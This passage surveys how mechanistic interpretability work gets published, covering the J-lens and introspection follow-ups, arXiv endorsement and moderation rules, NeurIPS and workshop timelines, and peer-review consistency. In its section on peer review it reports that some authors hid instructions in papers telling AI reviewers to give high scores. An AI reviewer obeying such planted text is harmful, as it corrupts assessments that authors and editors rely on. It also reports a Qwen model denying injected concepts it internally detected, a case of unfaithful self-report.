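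The J-lens spread quickly. By August 2026, Yan, Ding and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba had analysed it mathematically in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026). They described it as a linear approximation of how current activity affects the model's future output, and found that it mostly reflects a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. They used this analysis to make it better at reading out intermediate concepts. In their November survey, Barez and colleagues treated the J-lens as an established method alongside the logit lens and the tuned lens, although they noted that it still works mainly with single tokens. At least for Anthropic, a method published on the company's website can evidently enter the academic literature within a few months.

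Researchers have had more time to test an earlier thread article, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which appeared on the thread in October 2025 and on arXiv in January 2026. Its main experiment adds a pattern representing a concept to the model's internal activity, then tests whether the model notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) lists several follow-ups on open models. One reproduced the detection result in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Lederman and Mahowald also reproduced it, and investigated whether the models simply notice that the text they are reading looks improbable after the intervention.

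Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model's answers gave the wrong impression. The model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the middle of the network, which faded in the last layers. When they gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6%, which suggests that the document didn't just encourage the model to say yes. The basic effect therefore seems to be real in more than one family of models. It is still unclear whether the effect should be called "introspection", and Hoel, for one, thinks that less human-like explanations fit the data better.

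The laboratory can make this kind of testing much easier by releasing its tools. In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which partially trace the steps a model takes to a particular output. Two months later, it released software for making the graphs on popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By August, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode had published a joint article of replications and extensions. This was less independent than a replication by outsiders, since the inventors took part, but other groups now had tools they could use without Anthropic's help.

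### Publishing without a famous laboratory

Anthropic promoted the workspace paper with a video, posts on X and a short companion article, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). News coverage began on the day of publication. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported the main finding and noted that the paper used the word "conscious" more than 200 times. An unknown author who copied the thread's format would not reach the same audience. Hoel argued that the company's reach and design team also affect how people receive its claims, so press releases and research are becoming harder to tell apart.

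The design work is another obstacle. Distill's editors thought the real shortage was of people with the time and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills that interactive articles need. Their template is free, but a lab still needs people to do the work. A bare web page is easy to make, but it has no readers by default, whereas a new forum post is at least shown to people browsing the site.

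Neuronpedia, the interpretability tools site, uses its own blog mostly to announce tools that readers can use. In June 2026, it offered a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. It announced J-lens tools four days after Anthropic published the workspace paper, and an improved version of the lens in October. Readers can check a claim about an open model by examining the model, which they can't do with most claims about Claude.

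Neuronpedia also hosted the joint article on circuit tracing, which Lin (2025) announced in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* along with a video tutorial, free software and new features for the site's graph tool. This is close to the shared home for work by several institutions that Distill's editors had in mind. However, Neuronpedia is an imperfect example of an outsider finding readers alone, because several of its most prominent releases are open-model versions of methods that Anthropic had just publicised.

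## Preprints on arXiv

arXiv, a free archive that began in 1991, lets authors without a laboratory website put their results where academics look for papers. Library Learning Space (2026) reported in January 2026 that it held nearly three million manuscripts, mainly in computing, physics and mathematics. arXiv left Cornell University in July to become an independent non-profit. Volunteers look at submissions before they appear, and monthly submissions have doubled in two years, so arXiv has tightened its rules several times since October 2025.

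### From account to announcement

The author first opens an account, preferably with an institutional email address. Newcomers then need an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who confirms that their work is appropriate for the field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Before 21 January 2026, an academic email address was enough to qualify a first-time author. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions.

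arXiv's clearest instructions are on its *Math Endorsement* page. The author starts a submission and chooses a category, and arXiv emails a link to pass on to a possible endorser. Every abstract page has a link showing which of the paper's authors can endorse, so the natural people to ask are those whose work the result builds on. One endorsement is enough. arXiv doesn't expect endorsers to read the paper in detail or verify it, though some set their own conditions. One asks for the full draft and runs it through an automated AI review.

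Getting an endorsement may be the hardest step for a forum author with no academic contacts. It is easier with a co-author who has posted to arXiv before, because that person can submit the paper and only the submitter needs an endorsement. In mathematics, co-authors who claim the paper on their own accounts and have institutional email addresses may then be endorsed automatically for their next submission.

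Most interpretability papers belong in one of three computer science categories: cs.LG (machine learning), cs.CL (computation and language) or cs.AI (artificial intelligence). For example, a new way to train sparse autoencoders fits cs.LG, while a study of how a model handles grammar fits cs.CL, where NLP interpretability researchers are more likely to see it. Authors can cross-list a paper, which adds it to another category's mailings. Moderators can move a paper they think is in the wrong category.

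Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, articles should be complete final drafts. arXiv doesn't normally accept research proposals, course projects, undergraduate research or "very short work", so it could reject a student's short study of a single attention head even if the study was sound. Since February 2026, arXiv has also required a full English version, as Physics Today reported.

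According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv announces papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, with a submission cut-off at 14:00. A paper submitted at 13:00 on a Tuesday can be public seven hours later, while one submitted at 15:00 on a Friday waits until Monday evening.

Moderation can add to this. In a sample of announced papers from 2015 to July 2026, the median wait in cs.LG, cs.CL and cs.AI was one working day, and about nine in ten appeared within two. Papers in Computers and Society (cs.CY), where a study of AI's social effects might go, waited six working days on average, and about one in ten took 21 or more. The sample leaves out papers that arXiv rejected or was still holding, and it predates the record months of September and October. In October, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that good papers could be delayed "for days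 or weeks" (Gault 2026, 404 Media). An author with a deadline should probably allow at least two weeks.

arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only when it announces the paper, and never backdates it. A forum post is therefore better for establishing priority quickly. Authors who plan to submit to a conference should also check its anonymity rules before they post.

Moderators can decline a paper because they think it lacks originality or significance, or because it is poorly presented. They don't give feedback, so an author may never learn which of these was the problem. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, authors who appeal don't get detailed reasons either, and a denied appeal is final.

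After a paper is announced, authors can post corrected versions under the same identifier, though after the fifth version arXiv limits them to one a week. Earlier versions stay available, so readers can see how the claims changed. Withdrawing a paper doesn't erase it, because arXiv treats announced papers as part of the permanent record. It considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. This is worth considering before submitting a tentative result that one might later want to remove.

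### Tighter limits on content

arXiv considers computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, a rule it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators previously accepted these papers at their own discretion, according to The Decoder. The rule doesn't affect ordinary research papers, so in interpretability it mostly affects literature surveys and essays about where the field should go. Google DeepMind's forum essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* would probably count as a position paper.

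arXiv allows authors to use language models if they report any significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper. This is a different kind of rule from LessWrong's, which is mainly about who wrote the prose. An accurate paper that a model wrote could be acceptable on arXiv, with proper disclosure, and still fail LessWrong's detector.

Since May 2026, authors who submit unchecked AI output have risked a one-year suspension from arXiv. There must be "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted by CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and leftover remarks from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, arXiv will take each of the author's papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, Dietterich explained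 in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Because the standard of evidence is so high, the rule will probably catch careless authors more often than dishonest ones.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The limit covers all subjects, and rejected papers count towards it. Papers that a co-author submits don't count, according to a summary on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). Most researchers will rarely reach the limit, but a supervisor who submits for several students might, which is another reason for students to get their own endorsements.

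Avasthi (2026) objected that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time moderators have. arXiv says a small group of authors was using up too much of that time. Gault reported that it also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. This is awkward for interpretability, where the Circuits tradition favours short papers on a single circuit. Combining several small, related findings in one paper now looks safer than submitting them separately.

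### What a preprint adds to a good post

A preprint is easier to find and cite than a forum post describing the same experiment. It has an arXiv identifier, a DOI (the permanent reference number that journals also use) and normally an entry in Google Scholar, which covers forum posts poorly. Academics do sometimes cite posts, such as the logit lens post, but they don't always give the author or title. arXiv also has agreements with two outside preservation services, so its papers should remain available even if the site shuts down.

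The paper format helps readers from other fields. A neuroscientist knows roughly where in a paper to look for the sample size or the control experiment, and can decide whether to read it without understanding a forum's karma system.

arXiv even has a slow, formal equivalent of a comment thread. A researcher can submit a short paper commenting on another one, and the original authors can post a reply. Each critic gets only one such paper per target and has to put any later points in a revised version of it. With rare exceptions, the target must also be on arXiv, so critics can't normally use this system to answer a forum post.

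Posting a finding on arXiv doesn't make it more likely to be true. Moderators consider whether a paper is relevant, original and properly presented, but they don't rerun experiments or check that the results support the conclusions. arXiv tells authors that moderation is not peer review. Some readers will probably still trust a preprint more than the same text on a forum because it looks like a journal article, though the forum version may have had more scrutiny if it attracted a few good comments.

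### Turning a post into a paper

Heimersheim and Janiak's docstring post is a useful example of what turning a forum post into a paper involves. It already had a clear task, a comparison with chance and an honest statement of how much the circuit explained. A paper would need defined terms and more on related work, since arXiv expects submissions to be self-contained and many readers won't have followed earlier forum posts. Heimersheim and Janiak would also have to search the academic literature, including work on the same behaviour under another name, and they might find that someone had already done the experiment.

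A preprint should describe its methods in enough detail for a stranger to repeat them. A paper on the docstring circuit, for example, should list the token positions that the post left unspecified and identify the exact model. It should also explain how the researchers generated the prompts and what they substituted for the output of any attention head they disrupted.

Forum posts often mix results with guesses, and readers tend to like this. In a paper, the measured performance of the docstring circuit belongs with the results and the authors' unexplored leads in a separate discussion. Olsson and colleagues' induction heads article is a good model because it rates the strength of the evidence for each claim.

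Useful material from the comments, such as the later results on three-layer models from the docstring discussion, also has to go into the text. A working notebook may be enough for a post, but someone trying to reproduce a paper two years later will want a repository that records the software versions and random seeds and regenerates each figure.

Neel Nanda thinks writing an arXiv paper takes little extra effort after a careful post. The docstring example mostly supports him, since the post already contained the experiments and most of the argument. But Nanda is experienced at writing papers, and the opposing view is that learning academic writing takes newcomers real effort. They have to find out how much related work to include, how strongly they can word a claim and which details reviewers expect, and they may have nobody to ask. Much of this effort goes into the first paper, so it is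 easier to justify for someone who intends to write several.

A language model can do a lot of the reformatting. Letting one write the related work section is riskier, because arXiv can suspend an author for an invented reference.

### Getting lost in the daily list

The most common disappointment is probably that nobody notices the preprint. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October set another record, with 42,152 submissions, despite the October limit. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, and one month is too short to judge the limit.

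Submissions have grown especially fast in cs.AI, one of the categories that interpretability researchers use, rising more than sixfold in two years by Avasthi's account. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* lists 136,823 new articles in computer science as a whole that year, or about 375 a day.

Nobody can read every preprint on arXiv. In cs.LG alone, *Authors and titles for recent submissions* (2026) listed 718 entries over five days in mid-January 2026, or about 144 a day. A reader who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than an hour a day, and January had fewer submissions than the autumn months.

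arXiv doesn't rank papers by quality, so a careful circuit study appears in the same list as everything else announced that day. An unpopular forum post at least has a visible score. The author of an ignored preprint may never find out whether anyone opened it. Well-known researchers have followers who look out for their papers, but an unknown author usually has to tell people about the work directly. Most of the other readers will arrive later, through a search or a citation, so the title and abstract should name the behaviour, the model and the method in the words that an outsider would type.

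## Workshops and main-track conferences

Conferences assign reviewers to each paper, but authors have to meet a fixed deadline, keep to a page limit and wait months for a decision. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the big general machine learning conferences, and ACL is the main one for natural language processing. Workshops are quicker and less demanding.

### From deadline to poster

NeurIPS 2026 took papers in May for a conference in December. NeurIPS published these dates for its main track:

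| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Full paper due | 6 May | |
| Authors see the reviews | 22 July | 77 |
| Discussion between authors and reviewers starts | 27 July | 5 |
| Discussion with authors ends | 3 August | 7 |
| Reviewers finish discussing the paper among themselves | 10 August | 7 |
| Decision | 24 September | 45 |
| Main conference opens in Sydney | 8 December | 75 |

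The whole NeurIPS process takes 216 days, 141 of them before the decision. Anthropic's J-lens appeared in a paper by Alibaba researchers less than 141 days after Anthropic published it on its website.

NeurIPS (2026) requires every author to have a profile on OpenReview, the website it uses to manage reviewing. OpenReview automatically activates profiles that have an institutional email address but can take two weeks to approve others, so independent researchers should sign up early. Authors can't add or remove names after the abstract deadline, which is two days before the full paper is due.

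The main text can be up to nine pages long, including figures. References, appendices and a compulsory checklist on topics such as reproducibility and ethics don't count towards the limit. Reviewers don't have to read supplementary material, so the best evidence for a circuit needs to be in the main text. Papers are PDFs, so interactive diagrams have to go on a web page, which authors can link to only if it doesn't reveal who they are.

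The rest of the submission must be anonymous too. Authors leave out acknowledgements, remove identifying details from their code, and cite their own earlier work as though someone else had written it.

Researchers submitting to NeurIPS also choose a contribution type, and reviewers get guidance on how to judge each one. One type, negative results, looks useful for interpretability researchers, though NeurIPS expects to set a high bar for it and defines the contribution as "understanding a negative result". Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders would probably have fallen short because it left the cause of the failure open.

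An area chair, usually a more senior researcher, oversees the reviewers and recommends a decision. Authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can describe new experiments but can't upload a revised paper, and reviewers base their recommendation on the original. If Heimersheim and Janiak had submitted their work on the docstring circuit, they could have told reviewers about their later tests on three-layer models. But if the paper had needed those tests to be convincing, the reviewers might still have recommended rejecting it.

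After acceptance, authors prepare a camera-ready version, the final text for the proceedings. They get a tenth page, and NeurIPS expects them to revise the paper in response to the reviews. They also add a funding statement and a summary for the general public. At least one author has to register for in-person attendance. Someone presents the paper in Sydney, Atlanta or Paris, normally as a poster. If nobody registers and attends, NeurIPS can revoke the acceptance.

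NeurIPS publishes anonymous reviews of accepted papers, so later readers can see the objections. Authors can keep a rejected paper private at NeurIPS but not at ICLR, which makes rejected papers public under their authors' names. Someone with a tentative result may prefer NeurIPS for that reason alone.

### How many papers get in

The three conferences accept roughly a quarter of what they receive.

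| Conference | Main-track submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |

The ICML totals come from an ICML fact sheet (2026), and a forum user relayed the NeurIPS totals in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025). *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026), an article for the cloud company Nebius, counts 7,896 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2026, about 49% more than in 2025. Its ICML figure is 200 lower than ICML's own, so its NeurIPS figure may also be slightly off.

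ICLR has become more competitive. Submissions rose by 68% in a year, and the acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, according to a fact sheet by ICLR (2026).

The headline acceptance rate also depends on what organisers count as a submission. ICLR (2026) reported that authors withdrew 5,042 papers from the 2026 process and that organisers rejected another 779 for breaking rules, including some that cited nonexistent references. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that got an ordinary decision. Many of the authors who withdrew had presumably seen bad reviews, so this rate isn't evidence that an author can improve the odds just by staying in.

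Newcomers do worse than average. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. It also said many of them clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content, so the gap isn't good evidence of bias against outsiders. A careful first paper may have better prospects than the group's average suggests.

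Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 main-track papers from ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by topic. They labelled 13 papers as mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The total number of papers grew by 38% in 2025, so the topic grew much faster than the conferences, but it still made up only about 0.5% of that year's papers.

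Khanbayov and Kurban's software picked out candidate keywords from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then merged different wordings of the same term. This could easily miss relevant work. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, for example, doesn't have "mechanistic interpretability" in its title, so a conference paper with a similar title would be found under that term only through its authors' keywords. The choice of label can also change the count a lot. They found about 595 papers in 2025 under "reinforcement learning" alone, but 1,202 when they included its sub-topics.

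Some of the growth may also come from authors adding "mechanistic" where they would once have written only "interpretability". The count probably understates how much mechanistic interpretability research passes peer review, because it leaves out workshops and other conferences, including EMNLP, a large conference on natural language processing. It also can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate for the topic, because it includes only accepted papers.

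### What a workshop does differently

The field's first workshop of its own was at ICML 2024. Its organisers, in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024* (2024), called it a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. The second, at NeurIPS 2025, drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third at ICML 2026.

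The 2026 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability was much faster than a main track. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) lists a submission deadline of 8 May, decisions on 12 June and the meeting on 10 or 11 July. Authors therefore waited 35 days from the deadline for a decision and about nine weeks to present their work.

The deadline was also two days after the NeurIPS deadline, and the organisers explicitly welcomed papers under review there. An author could submit the same paper to both in one week and show it to specialists in Seoul before the NeurIPS reviews arrived. Workshops at NeurIPS can also serve as a fallback. NeurIPS (2026) suggested a workshop submission deadline of 29 August, more than a month after main-track authors saw their reviews and almost four weeks before they got a decision.

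Workshop papers can be short. The first mechanistic interpretability workshop, in 2024, accepted papers of up to four or eight pages, and at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS the limits were four or nine pages. Four pages is enough for a study of one attention head or a modest negative result, which a main-track reviewer might find too slight. The 2024 organisers also invited software, datasets, position pieces and distillations (clear explanations of existing work).

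Workshop reviewing is usually lighter than main-track reviewing. At the Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025, reviewers didn't know who the authors were, but authors couldn't reply to reviews, so they had no way to correct a reviewer who misread a circuit diagram before the decision. Papers that ICML had already accepted went into a separate track without a second peer review.

Both of these workshops are non-archival, but BlackboxNLP, the long-running workshop of the NLP interpretability community, also has an archival track. Its *Call for Papers* invites finished research of up to eight pages for that track. These papers go into the ACL Anthology and can't be published elsewhere. The workshop also takes two-page non-archival abstracts, and the abstract is the better choice for an author who hopes to turn a result into a main-track paper.

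A specialist workshop may not run every year, because its organisers have to compete for space at the conference. Neu and Paquette (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they accepted 44 of 247 proposals. They judged that about 70 more would have made great workshops, but the venue didn't have space for them. They also considered, case by case, whether to repeat an earlier workshop or let a new group run one on the same topic.

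By one unconfirmed count, the 2026 mechanistic interpretability workshop received about 800 submissions and accepted fewer than 200. That would put its acceptance rate below 25%, slightly lower than ICML's.

Even if the figure is right, the workshop may not have been harder to get into than ICML. Workshop submissions include short papers and unfinished work as well as papers that have already passed a conference's review. Space also affects the rate: if a room holds 200 posters, organisers will accept about 200 papers whether 400 or 800 are submitted. Authors lose very little by sending a finished NeurIPS submission to a non-archival workshop, so the workshop will attract papers that don't need its acceptance. A main-track acceptance uses up a paper's one chance at formal publication, which should make authors more selective about what they submit.

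### A journal without deadlines

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts submissions all year. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested. Conferences also judge how important a finding is, a criterion that ICLR's organisers call "entirely subjective". TMLR therefore suits careful replications and sound studies of minor circuits.

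Publishing in TMLR isn't necessarily quicker. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in TMLR that September. Under arXiv's newer rule on review articles, a similar review would have to go to the journal first.

TMLR authors can also get some conference exposure. NeurIPS (2026) invited 64 TMLR papers to its December meeting, including a paper on circuit discovery called *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

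### Posting the same work elsewhere

Authors can post a NeurIPS submission under their own names on arXiv, personal websites or social media, before or during review. The NeurIPS rule doesn't mention forums, but a LessWrong post should be acceptable on the same grounds. The public version can't say that the paper is under review at NeurIPS, and the submission can't link to a post that identifies its authors.

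The rules on publicity are less clear. NeurIPS warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break its anonymity policy, but doesn't define the term. One announcement to followers is probably fine, but a sustained campaign is risky, so a big launch is safest after the decision.

Reviewers must not look for preprints, but coming across one doesn't disqualify them. In a field this small, some reviewers will probably have read the forum post already. A leak can also break anonymity. During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of the submissions. ICLR then received reports of threats and attempted collusion, so it restored the earlier scores and reassigned the papers to new area chairs.

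Until 2024, ACL barred authors from posting a non-anonymous preprint from a month before the submission deadline until the decision. This was especially awkward for researchers who finished an experiment close to the deadline, because they had to choose between submitting to the conference and posting early to establish priority. ACL dropped the embargo in 2024, though submissions must still be anonymous.

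An early preprint also offers some protection against competitors. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS generally treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous, so reviewers weren't supposed to reject a submission for being similar to one of them. Authors still had to cite and discuss such papers. Anything older counted as prior work, even if it was only on arXiv.

Conferences are much stricter about a second formal submission. Authors can't send a paper to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it. They also can't split one study into several near-identical papers in the hope that one gets in. NeurIPS compares each submission with the authors' other archival submissions, and may reject both if either would make the other too small an advance. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors with several related submissions to cite and discuss them, and ICML may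 reject all their papers if they don't. As on arXiv, it is safer to combine small, related findings in one paper.

### Costs and career value

Neel Nanda thinks an arXiv version takes little extra effort, but he estimates that academic publication takes more than 10 to 20% of a project's time. In a ten-week project, that is at least one or two weeks of cutting, reformatting, answering reviewers and revising. This time is easier to justify if the researchers would have run the extra experiments anyway.

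Rejection can make the process much longer. Huang, Mairal and colleagues, in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, give a submission deadline of 22 January 2027 for the conference opening on 31 July. A paper submitted to NeurIPS in May 2026 and rejected in September could go to ICML next. If ICML accepted it, the authors would present it almost 15 months after first submitting it.

Many authors also have to review other people's papers, and mistakes in their reviewing can get their own papers rejected. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that ICML had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. NeurIPS hides a paper's reviews from all its authors while any of them is late in reviewing other papers.

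An employer or university will often pay for registration, flights and accommodation, but an independent researcher may have to cover them alone. Authors can nominate one student per NeurIPS paper for financial aid, in return for the student volunteering at the conference. ICML gave free registration to the top 25% of its reviewers in 2026. Having three NeurIPS sites should also make travel cheaper for some authors, since Paris is a much shorter trip than Sydney for most Europeans. In-person places at ICML sold out for the first time in 2026, so registering early is safer.

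A first accepted paper helps most when the people evaluating a researcher can't judge the work themselves. ICLR acknowledges that institutions use publication as a signal when they allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the importance of research may take years to become clear. A computer vision professor on a doctoral admissions committee may not be able to assess a circuit study, but knows what a NeurIPS acceptance means.

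Many American doctoral programmes have December deadlines, so applicants can include a NeurIPS acceptance from late September or a workshop acceptance from the end of that month. A paper submitted to ICML in January can only be listed as under review, in applications that are still open. An applicant who starts a project in the summer usually has to rely on a workshop paper, a preprint and a supervisor's letter.

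Publications can also help with visas. The American O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability", and applicants without a major international award normally need at least three of eight kinds of evidence. Scholarly articles are one kind and judging other people's work is another, so reviewing for a conference can help too. One paper won't be enough, and an immigration officer may find a forum post harder to assess than a paper in published proceedings.

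Acceptance has also become more useful in practice for people without academic contacts. For 2027, ICLR lets a person submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. It introduced the limit because the number of such submissions had grown quickly, and it named interpretability among the areas affected by AI-generated work, citing another conference's complaint about "slopterpretability". An independent researcher with two good results therefore has to pick one or find a qualified co-author who contributed to the other. ICLR describes the people it is limiting as those who have never published at a major conference, so a first acceptance should make it easier to submit more than one paper the next time.

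## What peer review adds to reliability

Nobody seems to have measured how much more often claims in accepted interpretability papers hold up than those in rejected or unreviewed ones. The closest evidence comes from two NeurIPS experiments that measured how often separate groups of reviewers made the same decision about the same paper.

### Two committees for each paper

In 2014, NeurIPS gave 10% of its submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 25.9% of those papers. The conference had grown more than fivefold by 2021, so NeurIPS (2021) ran a variant of the experiment to check whether decisions had become less consistent. Organisers picked 10% of the submissions at random and had two committees review each one. Of these papers, 882 were still under review when authors saw the first reviews.

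The result was much the same as in 2014. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. NeurIPS also published how many papers each side accepted, which were 206 and 195. A 23.0% disagreement rate among 882 papers means 203 split decisions, and the rest is arithmetic:

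| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The two committees made 401 acceptances. Both accepted the same 99 papers, which account for 198 of these. The other 203, or 50.6%, were for papers that only one committee accepted. If NeurIPS had run its whole review process again, about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed.

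Reviewers still did better than chance. If the two committees had accepted the same numbers of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on about 35% of submissions, and each would have rejected about 77% of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers also seem to be better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. Only 15% of the papers one committee rejected were accepted by the other, though this is partly because most papers get rejected anyway. Reviewers' quality scores for the accepted 2014 papers had no correlation with citations seven years later, but higher scores did go with greater impact among rejected papers that were published elsewhere.

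The 2021 NeurIPS experiment may exaggerate the disagreement a little. In 50 pairs, authors replied only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score, which probably hurt the other copy's chances. The acceptance rate was also lower for papers in the experiment (22.7%) than for the rest (25.8%). But *The Review Lottery* (2026) used a statistical model to simulate pairs of committees with ICLR data from 2017 to 2025, and its best-matched simulation for 2021 gave about the same disagreement rate as the NeurIPS experiment. The model can't replace a new experiment, but it doesn't require papers to be reviewed twice.

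These figures measure how consistently committees decide, not how often they are wrong. Conference reviewers judge whether a finding is new and important as well as whether it is correct, so two committees could agree that a circuit is real and disagree about whether to accept the paper. They could also both accept a false claim, and this would count as agreement. Acceptance by one committee raises the chance that a second would accept the paper, from about 23% to 49%, so the committees are responding to some of the same qualities. The experiments can't show how much of this agreement comes from judging correctness.

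Reviews can be useful even when decisions are inconsistent. Suppose two committees read a paper that doesn't compare its circuit with randomly chosen heads. One accepts the paper and asks for the comparison in the final version, while the other rejects it and recommends the same comparison before resubmission. The experiment would record a disagreement, but the authors would get the same good advice from both. Measuring how much reviews improve papers would require comparing versions from before and after review, ideally alongside similar papers that had no review. Even that would miss some of the effect, since authors often run controls before submitting because they expect reviewers to ask for them.

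### Less time for each review

Annual submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). At three reviews per paper, the 2025 total would require about 65,000 reviews. The pool of possible reviewers has grown too, so the work per person hasn't grown as fast as submissions, but a conference growing this fast has to rely on many people who are new to reviewing.

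Reviewers miss some errors that are easy to check. In a January 2026 report cited by Bai and colleagues, GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated text, counted 100 hallucinations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Invented references are a typical example. That is a small number for more than 5,000 accepted papers, but looking up a reference takes only a minute, compared with the days it can take to check a circuit.

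There is less evidence about reviews written by language models. ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 over reviewers' misuse of language models, which suggests that the misuse was common enough to worry the organisers. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to give high scores. Machine-written reviews may not be much worse than human ones. Bai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments did with each other, although GPT-4 was far less likely to discuss novelty. The bigger problem for checking whether a claim is true is that people and models both usually judge a paper from its text.

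### Two accepted accounts of one small network

The best example of this problem involves a network small enough to test on every possible input. Each input is a pair of rearrangements of five objects, and the network has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are only 14,400 possible inputs. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, so the task is called group composition. The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative.

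Each rearrangement can correspond to a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. In symbols, ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ρ(a) is the matrix for rearrangement a. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network uses this fact. In their account, it

- looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs;
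- multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
- scores each possible answer c by the trace, or sum of the diagonal, of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence for their theory. Two patterns that the theory predicted explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 output scores. The weights that encode the inputs consisted almost entirely of entries from two sets of matrices. They could recover the product matrix from the activity of the hidden neurons. Removing the part of the activity that corresponded to the main product matrix made the network do worse than random guessing, while removing the parts that the theory treated as noise did no harm. ICML accepted the paper in 2023.

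A year later, ICML accepted a paper that contradicted it. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an identical set-up but looked closely at each neuron's total input before the network sets negative values to zero. They found that this input took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets. A coset here is a set of rearrangements that share some feature, such as all 24 that move object 1 to place 5.

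A neuron for that coset adds two numbers, one for each input rearrangement. Each number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on what that rearrangement does. The weights make the sum zero exactly when the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5, so if the neuron fires, it rules out that move. Neurons for all 25 combinations of object and place are enough to identify the answer. In this account, the network works by elimination and never multiplies matrices.

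Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. Removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them, and the other two still scored at least 98%. They also changed the neurons so that a negative total became positive instead of zero. If the coset account is right, this should improve the network, because a negative total also rules out an answer, and that information is lost when the total is set to zero. The network's loss, a measure of its error, fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

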